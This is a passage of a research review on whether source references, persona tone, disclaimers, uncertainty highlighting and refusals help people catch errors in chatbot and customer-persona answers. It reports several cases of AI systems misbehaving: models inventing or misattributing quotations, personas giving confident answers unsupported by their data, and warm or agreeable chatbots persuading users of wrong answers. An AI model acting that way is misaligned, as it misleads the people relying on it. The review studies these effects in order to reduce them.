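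Participants rated the version with source icons and a sentence about confidence most helpful for judging accuracy (3.50 out of 5), even though they had nothing to open. A confidence label in a speech bubble scored lowest, at 3.34. People can feel well informed about an answer's accuracy when they have received nothing they could check. In interviews before the experiment, however, people asked for excerpts tied to particular claims so they wouldn't have to search a page.

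In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a system that helps writers develop stories about climate change from 162 research documents. Software compares each quotation in the system's answers with the text of the cited document and underlines the quotation in green for a close match, yellow for a partial one and red for a weak one. Clicking on a quotation opens the document at the matching passage.

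The yellow and red underlines were usually right. The software marked 84 of 1,340 quotations in those colors, and when the researchers checked them by hand, 79 were wrong. The model had invented 37, attributed 36 to the wrong source and paraphrased six. The researchers did not check the green ones. A close match makes invention unlikely, but even a word-perfect quotation can mislead when taken out of context.

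Twenty-six writers, journalists and other creative professionals used the system for 20 minutes with the underlines and 20 minutes without them. Both versions had numbered badges that led to the sources. Hovers over the badges fell from 3.5 per person without the underlines to about 1.2 with them. The badges showed the organisation, document type and year, so participants seem to have looked less at who had produced a source when a colour showed that the words matched. Total hovers over citations rose from 3.5 per person to 21.4 with the underlines, but this doesn't mean that checking rose sixfold, because 525 of the 555 hovers were over the underlines themselves, which the other version didn't have. Some of these may just have been the mouse crossing a line of text.

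The evidence that the colours directed attention is stronger. Among people who hovered over both kinds of mark, doubtful quotations received 3.2 hovers each and green ones 0.9. Looks at a source lasting under 30 seconds rose from 0.35 to 1.31 per person. The total number of sources opened rose from 1.8 to 2.6 and reading time rose from 105 to 192 seconds, but both increases could be due to chance. Nobody recorded whether the writers removed the 79 bad quotations from their scripts, which would have been the most useful result.

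Trust rose with the colours, from 4.58 to 5.11 out of 7, but fell with PaperTrail. The two studies used nearly the same questions about trust. One likely reason for the difference is that about 94% of the quotations had a reassuring green line, while PaperTrail drew attention to unsupported and missing claims. Neither study scored the model's text as a whole, so we can't tell which study's readers ended up with the more accurate impression.

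### Cutting the source down

Irons and colleagues' experiment used paragraphs chosen by matching words, but a passage can share an answer's vocabulary without containing the reason for it. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) uses a stricter test, in which a passage qualifies only if the same model gives an equivalent answer to the same question when given only that passage. A qualifying passage is minimal if removing any one sentence would change the answer.

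The cheaper versions of their system, called BLIP, divide a document into 20 blocks and add the most relevant ones until the model repeats its original answer. They then remove sentences as long as the model still gives that answer. For scientific papers of about 9,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that models process), roughly 3% of the text remained. The search took about eight seconds and cost 1.3 times as much as generating the original answer. When the researchers asked GPT-4o which sentences its answer came from, the sentences it named reproduced the answer only 74% of the time.

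Lin and colleagues showed the passages to eight people, who used them to judge answers about police reports, legal documents, scientific papers and financial documents. On a five-point scale, they rated BLIP's passages 4.75 for usefulness and ordinary retrieved text 3.1. They thought BLIP's passages contained the right amount of information 82% of the time, compared with 21% for the retrieved text. When they had no passage or a poor one, they often searched the document for keywords, typically skimming about 18 matches. These ratings are opinions, and the researchers didn't time the participants or check whether their judgements were correct, so it's unclear whether BLIP's passages help people catch more errors.

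References could plausibly help people catch errors, since a minimal passage would expose some mistakes by being short. In one police record, the passage behind an answer about officers who had used force named a man only as the "reporting officer". Participants could see that the passage left open whether he had used force, which would have been hard to spot in a 35-page file.

A passage that reproduces an answer can still be the wrong explanation for it. If the model can already produce the answer from its training, almost any sentence on the subject might pass the test. BLIP also keeps only the text the model needs to reproduce its answer, which may be less than a reader needs to judge it. If the forum post behind Ruth's complaint about login codes had begun, "I sell a rival login system," BLIP would have deleted that sentence because the model's answer didn't depend on it. The passage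 would then be quicker to check against Ruth's words, but a reader could no longer discover that the view wasn't a customer's.

### From facts to a persona's advice

These experiments best support placing a short passage next to the answer, with no verdict attached. In Irons and colleagues' study, people caught as many errors with the passage as with the full article, and in less time, at least for simple facts. Making mismatches visible probably helps too, since contradictory explanations misled fewer people and doubtful quotations drew more attention. Ease of checking matters mainly because so few people will make more effort. Most of Kim and colleagues' participants never opened a link, and those who did spent an extra minute on a question. A direct test would replace the links in their experiment with a short excerpt, but none of these studies made that comparison.

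An expert persona's factual claims are much like the answers in these experiments. If a cardiologist persona gives the wrong starting dose of a drug, a sentence from the prescribing guidelines beside the claim should help users catch the error about as well as the paragraphs helped people catch a wrong location. But a persona usually also explains its reasons in the fluent first person, so the most relevant result from Kim and colleagues is the 7.6-point gain from sources with an explanation, rather than the 16.2-point gain from sources alone. Experiments that change a persona's manner test whether the role adds to this effect.

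Results will probably be worse for opinions and advice than in Kim and colleagues' and Irons and colleagues' experiments, where the evidence could contradict a wrong answer. Ruth's forum post matches her claim whether or not her complaint is typical, so readers might accept the claim about as often as participants accepted a right answer after opening a source for it, which was 82% of the time. To reveal a mismatch, the designer would have to show a different kind of evidence, such as the 380 comments from older customers who had no trouble with the code.

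Advice is also harder to score. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) counts inappropriately handing over a decision as overreliance as well, and extends the term to relationship advice and emotional support. A pharmacy that lets Ruth decide its security policy is relying on her too much, even if her advice turns out well. The paper also warns that models' tendency to agree with users can make an output seem accurate when it fits what the user already believes. A designer who dislikes login codes may therefore be the least likely to open Ruth's link.

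In the two studies closest to advice, NASA researchers edited drafts and writers developed scripts. Neither task had a single right answer, and in both studies people's trust changed, but there was no clear evidence that their work did. In a better test, the experimenter could plant known faults in a persona's suggestions, such as a misattributed view, an unusual complaint presented as common, or a recommendation that doesn't follow from its evidence, and then count how many of each kind remain in the finished design.

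## Experiments that change the persona's manner or identity

The experiments described so far varied the evidence that came with an answer, while the assistant's manner stayed much the same. A persona also has a tone and usually an identity, which might affect whether people check a reference or need one to be convinced. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 varied a chatbot's manner or role. Most used health advice or general-knowledge questions, and none of their personas represented a group of customers, as Ruth does.

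### A scientific and a friendly adviser

In *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026) showed 57 people a conversation about coffee and heart health with a chatbot called Coda. Participants pressed a button to send each of three prepared questions, and the answer appeared as if Coda were typing it. Some participants saw a friendly Coda, which used emojis and jokes and said filtered coffee is "tastier too". The others saw a scientific Coda, which described filtered coffee as "less atherogenic", meaning less likely to clog the arteries.

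One of Coda's three answers contained an error, such as a caffeine limit of 600 mg a day instead of 400 mg. Each answer had two links below it, one to a page that looked like a journal article and one to a page that looked like a popular health site. Both pages were accurate. Participants then answered one true-or-false question about each answer and earned a small bonus for each correct response.

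Degachi and colleagues expected the scientific persona to sound more certain and so discourage checking. Of the 57 participants, 38 opened no link with either persona, and the persona had no significant effect on how many different links people opened. However, counting return visits, people loaded source pages significantly more often with the friendly persona (p = 0.007).

There was no significant difference in how often participants agreed with Coda, how many questions they got right, or how much they trusted it. The first four rows below use a scale from 3 to 15 (midpoint 9), and satisfaction uses an 11-point scale.

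| Average rating | Friendly | Scientific |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 11.45 | 11.39 |
| Benevolence | 10.10 | 10.64 |
| General trust | 9.59 | 9.93 |
| Risk | 8.45 | 7.89 |
| Satisfaction | 7.79 | 7.57 |

Participants thus rated both versions as fairly competent and low in risk, although one answer in three had misinformed them.

### How much 57 people can show

The result on return visits is fragile. Participants loaded source pages 3.6 times on average, but the median was zero, and four people loaded them more than 20 times each, making at least 84 of the roughly 203 visits. At least three of those four would land in the same group by chance about three times in five, which would make that group seem more inclined to check sources.

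Degachi and colleagues analysed the visits with Poisson regression, which assumes that the variance of a count is about equal to its mean after allowing for the predictors. The raw variance was about 58, or 16 times the mean. If φ is the ratio of variance to mean that remains after allowing for the predictors, the standard errors should be larger by a factor of √φ, and the effect of persona stays significant only if φ is below about 1.9. The predictors would have to account for nearly all of the excess variance, and the researchers report no correction for any that remains.

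The size of the effect is also hard to interpret. The regression estimates 18 coefficients from 57 people, including interactions between persona, attitudes to AI and health literacy. Because of these interactions, the coefficient for the scientific persona (−71) applies only to people with high health literacy who score zero for both acceptance and fear of AI. Taken literally, it means that the scientific persona divides their visits by e⁷¹, a number with 31 digits. An estimate this extreme probably reflects the behaviour of a few individuals.

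The null results are no more reliable. Each participant saw only one wrong answer, and there were about 28 people per persona. With so little data, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the persona changed the share of people accepting the error by about 35 percentage points. By comparison, adding sources to a bare answer in Kim and colleagues' experiment lowered acceptance of wrong answers by ten points. The true-or-false questions also added noise, since people could be right by accident. One participant who had read the false limit of 600 mg reasoned that 500 mg "is near that" and so correctly marked 500 mg as excessive.

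The persona's effect seemed to reverse depending on health literacy, the ability to find, understand and use health information. People with high health literacy clicked on fewer links when they met the scientific persona, as the researchers had predicted, but people with low health literacy clicked on more. The low-literacy group also saw more risk in the scientific persona than in the friendly one (9.10 against 8.14), while the middle group saw less (7.67 against 9.17).

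Degachi and colleagues suggest that people with low health literacy found the scientific answers hard to follow and went to the sources for help. Some participants did complain that Coda was difficult to understand. People with high health literacy might instead have taken the formal style as a sign of authority. Both explanations are plausible, but only 17 participants had low health literacy, about eight or nine per persona.

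### The scientist also named sources

The two personas also supported their claims differently. The scientific one attributed its claims to "Mendoza et al. (2023)", a 2018 literature review and a named dietitian, wrote that doctors often recommend green tea, and gave percentages that the friendly one left out. The friendly persona instead referred to other people's experience: "We know many folks who have shared their experience with reducing caffeine." Both had the same links, but the scientific text seemed much better sourced to anyone who didn't open them.

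Any difference between the personas could therefore come from formality, statistics or named authorities. These might work against each other. A named study could satisfy readers who would otherwise have clicked, or give them a reason to look it up. Changing only the style while keeping the names and figures identical would separate the effect of manner from that of apparent sourcing.

Participants' explanations for their true-or-false answers suggest that the links mattered less than Coda's text. In more than 100 explanations, participants stated facts without saying where they came from. They cited the chatbot in over 40 and a link in fewer than 20. One person was satisfied because Coda "also pasted source links", but admitted not having checked them.

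### Warmth and the decision to check

A larger experiment varied warmth alone. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six hard multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that got three of them wrong. It might say, for example, that Asian elephants were the first non-primates to recognise themselves in a mirror, when the correct answer was bottlenose dolphins. Some participants had a neutral chatbot, and others had a warm one that gave the same answers in friendlier words, opened with "Amazing question!" and added emojis. All the prepared answers included working links. Participants could also search the web or ask another chatbot, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

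Participants checked answers far more than people in most of the earlier experiments. On a typical question, more than 60% visited at least one other page. But links in the chatbot's answers accounted for only 1% of the pages visited, excluding AI tools. People evidently preferred to these links a button below the chatbot that opened Google results for the question. The participants were an unusual group because they had agreed to install tracking software, and most people who started the survey quit when they learned of it.

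Checking was largely habitual. Eighty-two people visited a page other than an AI tool for every one of the six questions, and 63 never did. Warmth had no significant effect on the odds of visiting such a page, but the estimate is very imprecise: the data are compatible with warmth cutting those odds by 90% or tripling them.

Participants agreed with the warm chatbot more often than with the neutral one when it was wrong (p = .030). They also did so when it was right, though this difference narrowly missed significance (p = .057). Yazan and colleagues conclude from the first result that warmth leads to overreliance. But the two effects are almost the same size, at 0.72 and 0.66 on their model's log-odds scale, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

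These coefficients imply roughly the following for an average participant on an average question:

| Chatbot | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 75% | 35% | 40 points |
| Warm | 85% | 53% | 32 points |

The figures are consistent with a chatbot that is more persuasive whether or not it is right. Discrimination falls in the table because the same shift in log-odds changes a percentage more when it starts near 50%. When Yazan and colleagues analysed all the answers together, the rise in agreement was not significant (p = .077). Their model adjusts for participants' trust in chatbots and for how hard they thought the question was for the chatbot. Participants gave both ratings after seeing the chatbot's answers, so warmth could have influenced the ratings, and its total effect on agreement might be larger or smaller than the model's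 estimate.

Warmth did not significantly reduce the number of questions people got right, even where the chatbot was wrong. With four options, someone who rejects the chatbot's wrong answer can still choose another wrong one. Visiting more web pages didn't improve accuracy either. The researchers had chosen wrong answers common in search results, so a quick search could confirm the chatbot's mistake.

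In a second experiment, reported in *Personalized to Persuade*, the same team (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) found that warmth could make a chatbot less persuasive. They asked 407 people whether a fictional city should follow an expert panel's advice to set aside money for the risks of a new flood barrier. An AI assistant then argued against the experts. It was either neutral or warm, and gave either plain explanations or analogies from the participant's job, studies or hobbies.

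The plain, neutral assistant reduced people's confidence in the experts most. Adding either warmth or personal analogies weakened this effect, but adding both largely restored it. In every group, most people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation, and neither feature detectably changed these decisions. The task had no correct answer and nothing to look up, so the experiment doesn't test how warmth affects the use of references. It does give reason to doubt that a friendly persona is always more convincing.

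### Personality and credibility

"Warmth" covers several kinds of behaviour, which may explain some of these mixed results. Byeon, Oh and Hsieh (2026) tested five personality traits separately in *Understanding the Effects of Conversational Agent Personality on the Credibility*. They had GPT-4 rewrite answers about a trip to Iceland, a spaghetti recipe and the plot of a film so that each trait was high or low. 190 people read screenshots and rated the information from 1 to 7 for believability, accuracy, trustworthiness, bias and completeness.

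| Trait | Credibility when the trait was high | Credibility when it was low |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 5.57 | 3.85 |
| Agreeableness | 4.83 | 3.81 |
| Openness | 4.87 | 5.06 |
| Extraversion | 4.71 | 5.34 |
| Neuroticism | 4.58 | 5.20 |

All the differences except the one for openness were significant. Kind and encouraging answers gained credibility, while highly sociable and energetic ones lost it. The warm chatbot in *The Decision to Verify* was both encouraging and energetic, so the two effects may have partly cancelled each other out.

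Conscientiousness made a difference of 1.72 points in Byeon and colleagues' experiment. Li and Aral asked about the same five qualities on a seven-point scale and found that references raised trust by only 0.091 points. The two figures don't show how much more a careful manner matters than a reference, because Byeon and colleagues compared two extremes of conscientiousness. The low-conscientiousness version of the recipe included the instruction "Garlic, chop up a few cloves". A designer who starts with an ordinary chatbot could expect only part of the gain.

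The careful version also contained more information, so participants had good reason to find it more complete. It averaged 208 words against 141 for the careless one, and it gave exact quantities, timings and alternative ingredients. Byeon and colleagues adjusted for length in a further analysis, but word count doesn't measure precision. The result may therefore be due as much to content as to personality. Even so, GPT-4 wrote the careful version from a one-line prompt without consulting any new source, and participants had no references to check. Byeon and colleagues warn that somebody could use the same method to make poor information more credible.

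### Identity as an implied source

A persona's identity can suggest where its knowledge comes from. *RecoveryTeller*, a chatbot for people recovering from eating disorders, had the persona of someone who had recovered. *Collective Voice* (2025) compares it with a lay-mentor persona. Participants often felt that the recovered peer understood them, but this did not always make them trust its information. Its suggestions gained credibility because participants supposed that it drew on the experiences of many people who had recovered. One participant said that if RecoveryTeller had the persona of an experienced doctor, "then I might interpret it as professional expertise". A developer can give a chatbot that persona by changing a line of text, without adding any medical evidence.

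Identity also matters when evidence contradicts a persona. In an experiment in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026), 120 people chatted with a friendly persona called Drew, who made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, either Drew, an expert persona called Dr. Kerry or a web page corrected the claim.

All three corrections reduced belief in the claim about equally. But participants rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when Drew made the correction, compared with 4.79 when Dr. Kerry did and 4.76 when the web page did. Ratings of Drew's expertise followed the same pattern. Sen and Lee conclude that outside corrections damaged Drew's credibility and self-correction did not. However, participants rated Drew only at the end, so self-correction may instead have raised its credibility.

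Sen and Lee recommend that social chatbots correct their own mistakes. This is good advice for keeping users' trust, but it may not help them judge the next claim. Drew made the same error in every group, and a developer can script an admission without making the system any more reliable. A reference that contradicts a persona works much like the web page in this study, and users may be right to trust the persona somewhat less after seeing it.

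### Competing with references or prompting people to use them

A persona's manner could weaken the influence of references by making people less likely to check them, or by making a claim more acceptable whether people check or not. There is little evidence so far that manner affects checking. Neither Coda's manner nor the warmth of Yazan and colleagues' chatbot had a clear effect on whether people looked at sources, though both experiments could have missed a large effect.

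The evidence for the second is better. People accepted more wrong answers from a warm chatbot even though they had links and a search engine. When people had neither, a careful manner made information more credible. Degachi and colleagues also cite earlier work in which an assertive style affected trust while disclaimers did not. The flood-barrier experiment, where warmth alone made the assistant less persuasive, and the similar trust ratings for the two versions of Coda are evidence against it.

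If a persona's manner does make everyone more likely to accept its claims, many more people would have to check them to offset the effect. Suppose a warm persona raises acceptance of wrong answers by five percentage points, whether or not people check, and checking lowers it by 12.8 points, the gap in Kim and colleagues' experiment. To cancel the effect of warmth, the share of people who check would have to rise by 5 / 12.8, or 39 percentage points, from the 26% in that experiment to 65%.

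None of these experiments tested the same personas with and without references, so they can't show whether a persona's manner makes references less effective. Suppose references lower acceptance of wrong answers by ten percentage points with a neutral persona but only five with a warm one. Detecting that difference would take about 10,500 people if each judged one wrong answer, and fewer if each judged several.

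Degachi and colleagues are more hopeful that designers can use a persona to prompt checking. For people with low health literacy, they propose warm, informal answers when the system's confidence is high and colder, more scientific ones when it is low. The proposal relies on a pattern seen in 17 people, and the system would have to detect both the user's health literacy and when its own answers are doubtful. For users with high health literacy, the same change might discourage checking. The colder style would also make answers harder to understand when they are most likely to be wrong, which would leave users who still don't click on the references worse off.

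A persona could ask people to check its answers. Both versions of Coda ended every answer by inviting participants to read more in the links, but two-thirds of them opened none. A more specific request, such as "Compare this limit with the figure in the first link", might work better because the reader would know what to look for and why, but none of these experiments tried one.

Designers have less freedom with a typical-user persona, because its manner should reflect how real users feel. Ruth misrepresents older customers if she is calm and careful when they are angry about the pharmacy's login code, or if she is angry when they are only mildly annoyed, even if every complaint she makes links to a real post. Her tone needs support from the customers' comments as much as her opinions do, and a link to a post that makes the same complaint may not provide it.

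## Disclaimers, uncertainty marks and declining to answer

A persona, whatever its manner, can come with a statement of what its data doesn't cover. Suppose the pharmacy asks Ruth whether people her age would pay for same-day delivery. No customer in her data has mentioned it, but the model writes, "We'd happily pay three dollars." The system's designer could handle this reply in three ways.

A general disclaimer would put "AI can make mistakes" below every one of Ruth's replies. The reader learns that Ruth is sometimes wrong, but not whether she is wrong about delivery. An uncertainty mark would colour the words "three dollars" orange. This singles out the price, but the reader still has a figure and can't tell whether customers disagreed about it or never mentioned it. If Ruth declines to answer, she says that none of the comments she is based on are about paying for delivery, so the reader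 gets no price and knows why.

A disclaimer is the same on every suggestion, so it gives readers no information about which ones are sound. It can help only by prompting them to think harder or to check.

### A question the survey never asked

The most direct evidence on abstention comes from an experiment with typical-user personas. In *You Always Get an Answer*, Kaate, Salminen and colleagues (2025) had 54 people question Linda or Mark, two personas built from a Pew Research survey of 10,260 Americans about AI. The researchers' system, Survey2Persona, groups respondents who answered alike and gives each group a name and a profile. To keep the replies within the data, the system finds the survey questions relevant to a user's question and passes them to a language model, along with the percentage of the group that gave each answer.

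The participants, mostly researchers and engineers, played an AI company employee who had to answer seven questions about the persona. One was how the persona felt about using generative AI to write social media posts, a topic the survey hadn't covered. The correct answer was that the persona provided no information. The other options were that it was opposed, was in favour, was not sure, or refused to answer.

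The persona gave 28 of the 54 users (52%) a plausible answer without any basis, and 16 of those 28 (57%) then got the question wrong. Those 16 were 30% of all users.

The 52% is harder to interpret. Kaate and colleagues define a plausible answer as one in which the persona did not explicitly mention that it couldn't answer. Yet in 14 of the 28 cases they counted, the persona did admit to having no data, usually while offering related statistics as well. By the written definition, only 14 users (26%) received an invented answer, and 11 of them (79%) were misled. Kaate and colleagues also describe the one user who went wrong after a plain refusal, which makes it possible to separate the two kinds of reply:

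| What the persona's reply contained | Users | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Only an admission that it had no data | 25 | 24 (96%) |
| An admission and a plausible answer | 14 | 9 (64%) |
| Only a plausible answer | 14 | 3 (21%) |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

A plain refusal worked almost perfectly (96%). Users did worse when the persona also kept talking (64%), and a gap this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. The admission still seems to have helped users who got a plausible answer, though that comparison is borderline (p ≈ 0.05). The reply each user got depended on how they phrased the question and on randomness in the generated text, not on random assignment, so the users in each row may have differed in other ways.

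Some participants who answered wrongly may not have believed an invented opinion. One reasoned, "It has no specific information so I'm not sure," and so seems to have understood the reply but may have picked the wrong option. Kaate and colleagues don't report how many errors were of this kind. On the other hand, the list of options reminded everybody that the persona might have no information. A designer at work has no such list and might be easier to mislead.

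### Real numbers, wrong question

The unfounded answers were rarely entirely invented. One persona replied that 72% of its group wanted social media companies to prioritize accurate decisions over quick ones when looking for false information. The figure came from survey items about a different subject. If the designers had linked to the survey question, a user who opened the link would have seen the figure confirmed and might have trusted the reply more.

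Personas can also present missing data as an attitude, which an ordinary chatbot rarely has reason to do. One reply said that the group was not very familiar with AI writing on social media, "so we don't have a strong opinion on it". Nothing in the survey supported this claim about people's views. A company might conclude that its customers are indifferent to a feature when nobody has asked them.

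This confusion is easy when personas speak in the first person. If Ruth answers "I'm not sure about delivery", she could mean that older customers are undecided or that the pharmacy has no comments about it. Users could even mistake Sycamore's fixed refusal, in which the persona lacks enough information "based on my experiences", for a researcher's inexperience. A refusal would be clearer as a system message outside the character, such as "None of the 20 interviews covers this."

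Twelve users received a plausible answer and still chose the right option. Kaate and colleagues attribute their doubts to how little information the replies contained, or to something suspicious in how the persona answered. But nine of the 12 had also read an admission that there was no data, which is probably the main reason for their doubts. Only the other three chose correctly without reading such an admission.

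Long replies irritated many users. One, on reaching the admission, said, "The rest was not needed." Models also write at length when they have good evidence, so length would be a poor warning sign, although Kaate and colleagues suggest telling users that it could serve as one.

Six users asked the persona about the topic again, which they did for none of the other six questions. The persona kept replying that it had no specific answer, and two of these users still got the question wrong. Neither profession nor experience with personas or chatbots made a detectable difference, though the groups were so small that only a large effect would have shown.

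### Warnings that never change

Kaate and colleagues recommend warning users before each session that the persona has limited data and may invent answers. They didn't test this, because the admissions that helped users came in reply to the question itself. Experiments on general warnings have mostly used ordinary chatbots, and their results are weaker. In 2024, Metzger and colleagues found that disclaimers had little effect on users' trust, while an assertive style did affect it.

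Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students three cases, each written to fit two diagnoses. After choosing one, students saw feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, supporting the other. They changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time when the feedback had a prominent warning and 15.3% of the time when it didn't.

This result is less decisive than the paper's title suggests. The confidence interval is wide enough that the warning could have roughly halved or doubled the rate of changes. Kıyak and colleagues also point out that the students rarely followed the feedback, so a warning could not have reduced their reliance much. Since both diagnoses fitted each case, a student who switched wasn't necessarily making a mistake.

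A disclaimer worked better in an experiment where people followed bad advice more often. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), 400 people answered two logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered first on their own, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o that could be good or bad. For some, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it, because the model might lack "complete information about your context". For others, the words the model was least certain of were marked in colour.

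The table covers only cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer. For the jars, a participant accepted advice if they moved their estimate more than halfway towards it, and advice was good if following it would have improved the estimate.

| Task | Added to the advice | Accepted good advice | Accepted bad advice | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Nothing | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
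| Logic | Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Logic | Uncertainty marks | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Jars | Nothing | 80% | 61% | 19 points |
| Jars | Disclaimer | 74% | 53% | 21 points |
| Jars | Uncertainty marks | 80% | 58% | 22 points |

On the logic questions, the disclaimer raised discrimination by 17 points without noticeably slowing people down. Perhaps it prompted them to reread the question, whose answer they could check by reasoning. The disclaimer raised discrimination by only two points when the task was to count hidden beans, where people had no comparable way to check the answer.

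The gain on logic may also be due to chance, since its standard error is roughly 11 points. Bo and colleagues use the ratio of the two acceptance rates instead of the difference, and the logic gain was the only significant result (p = .04) among 12 comparisons on that measure. They also caution that people learn to ignore a warning that never changes. Their participants saw it four times, while somebody who uses a persona every week would see it hundreds of times.

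More detailed warnings lower trust, but this doesn't necessarily mean they improve judgement. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested 500 people who read five health conversations with a chatbot. A baseline group saw only the line "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of the screen. The others first read a series of cards, each describing one risk of language models with an example of a faulty health answer. Some also read about how models work, including why their sources are hard to trace.

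Trust averaged 2.73 out of 5 with the cards and 3.13 without them, and it fell further when the risks were specific to health. Explaining how models work had no clear additional effect. Participants who saw the cards were no more confident about when to use a chatbot (3.85 out of 5, against 3.97 without the cards, a difference that could be due to chance). The cards were associated with higher confidence among people who knew more about AI, but lower confidence among people who don't much enjoy analytical thinking.

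Every group saw some warning, so the experiment can't show whether the short line has any effect. The cards also had a five-second delay and asked people to rate each risk, so they may have worked partly because they had people's full attention. Zhou and colleagues didn't ask participants to find errors in the chatbot's answers, so it's unclear whether the more sceptical readers would have rejected the actual errors.

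An explanation of how a system works can even reassure people. Li and Aral showed one group Google's text about its AI Overviews, which describes advantages and drawbacks but also includes the claim that "high quality web results" greatly reduce the errors of language models. The text had no average effect on trust or on willingness to share the answers, but both rose among people who had never used generative AI, who were presumably least able to judge whether the reassurance was justified. A note on a persona reading "based on real customer interviews" might have a similar effect on a designer who is new to personas.

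Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed 18 studies in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* and concluded that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they examined. Their review includes the studies by Kaate, Kıyak and Bo and their colleagues, so it doesn't add independent support to those results. When a disclaimer like Grammarly's appears beside advice under a real author's name, a reader warned that the advice may be mistaken could still believe that the author gave it.

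### Marking the doubtful words

Marking particular words could in principle show users which parts of an answer to doubt, which a general disclaimer can't do, provided that the marked words are wrong more often than the others. Bo and colleagues based their marks on the probability the model assigned to each token as it wrote. They coloured a token red if its log probability was below −1 (a probability below about 37%) and pink if its probability was between 37% and 61%.

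These probabilities reflect wording as much as facts. A model choosing between "about", "roughly" and "around" may give each a low probability even when it gives the number that follows a very high one. It can also assign a high probability to a common falsehood. If Ruth's model has learned a stereotype about older people and technology, the stereotype could appear without an uncertainty mark because the model rates it as the most likely text.

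On the logic questions, the uncertainty marks reduced acceptance of good advice by 14 points and of bad advice by 18 points, so people's ability to tell the two apart hardly changed. Participants also found marked advice less helpful and less accurate, and spent longer on it. They became more confident after wrong decisions than after right ones, but with the disclaimer, people who followed bad advice gained less confidence than those who followed good advice.

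Li and Aral tested two versions of certainty marks on their AI search answers. One highlighted only low-certainty text, in orange, and the other also highlighted high-certainty text, in green. Both lowered trust and willingness to share, but orange alone lowered them more. Li and Aral conclude that showing confidence reduces trust "whether that confidence is high or low". But no participant saw green marks alone, so the orange marks could have caused the whole loss and the green marks could have partly offset it.

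Lower trust would be welcome if it fell on the faulty answers. Trust dropped significantly for five of the nine topics, including both topics with faulty answers, inflation and vaccines. This is weak evidence that the marks helped people identify faulty answers, because five topics drawn at random would include both faulty ones 28% of the time. The marks also didn't encourage closer reading, since people who saw them spent less time on the answers than people who saw the same text unmarked.

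Uninformative confidence labels also swayed readers in Warren and colleagues' experiment, so a designer who wants to mark a persona's doubtful claims first has to check that the marks identify errors. For a typical-user persona, the number of underlying comments that agree with a claim might be a better basis for the marks than token probabilities. Ruth's complaint about login codes would then be marked because only 20 of the 400 comments on the subject report any trouble.

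### A provenance card for Ruth

That count belongs to the persona's data, and Truss's proposed Persona Provenance Card is meant to document such data. The card has four fields. It extends two existing kinds of document, model cards and datasheets, which describe a trained model and a dataset. Filled in for Ruth with invented figures, it might look like this:

| Field | What the field records | Ruth's entry |
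|---|---|---|
| Data provenance | Channels, collection method and dates | Customer forum and support emails, January to June 2026; posts by people who gave their age as over 70, not verified |
| Model specifications | Underlying model and its risks | General-purpose language model; may repeat stereotypes about age |
| Segment metrics | Number of users and messages | 310 customers, 1,150 messages |
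| Topic coverage | Subjects with and without evidence | Prescription renewals (620 messages), login (400), prices (130); nothing on delivery |

A designer could see at once from this card that Ruth has no basis for her opinion on delivery. The words "not verified" are a reason to wonder whether a seller of login systems wrote some of the posts. The model field is the least useful for judging a single suggestion because its warnings apply equally to everything Ruth says.

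The card could do harm in the case of the login-code complaint, because 400 messages look like strong support even though most report no trouble. Truss proposes counting messages and listing topics, but not sorting messages by opinion. Adding "20 of 400 report difficulty" would correct the impression. The card also has no field for whether Ruth's advice follows from the complaint.

The professionals Truss interviewed had asked for confidence scores and source traces. They liked PersonaCite's explicit statements that data was missing, but worried that a persona's answers might still go subtly beyond the evidence. Truss has not tested whether designers who see a card accept fewer unfounded suggestions.

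The nearest evidence comes from Cabrera and colleagues, whose work Blanchard and colleagues describe in their review. In three domains, people caught more errors and relied on an AI system more appropriately when they had a description of where it tends to fail. A list of topics that lack evidence is similar, but it identifies gaps in the data rather than an observed pattern of errors.

A designer may also read the card once and forget it by the twentieth reply, whereas Kaate and colleagues' users had the admission in front of them when they answered. The system could do something similar by printing the relevant line of the card, such as "Delivery: 0 messages", beside each reply. If it can reliably pick the relevant line, it might as well have Ruth decline to answer.

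### What a refusal costs

Declining has a cost when the data could have supported an answer. Kaate and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of when it is worth paying. Without an admission, a plausible answer misled 79% of users, and after a plain refusal 4% went wrong, so each justified refusal prevents about 0.75 errors. Assume that an unjustified refusal costs one sound answer that the user would have accepted. Let *p* be the share of refusals that are justified, *H* the harm of accepting an unfounded answer and *B* the benefit of accepting a sound one. Refusing is worthwhile overall if

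*p* × 0.75*H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*

If an unfounded answer does as much harm as a sound one does good, more than 57% of refusals have to be justified. If it does four times as much harm, the share falls to 25%. Sycamore's grounded personas declined 48 turns, so at least 28 of those refusals would have had to be justified in the first case and about 12 in the second. The 0.75 comes from one question and a few dozen users, and it assumes that the persona would otherwise have made something up. Survey2Persona's personas often declined without a strict check.

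The calculation also leaves out what people do after a refusal. They may ask real customers, which is the best outcome, or turn to a persona built from a role prompt, which always answers. The switch to a role-prompt persona seems more likely when refusals are as frequent as Sycamore's.

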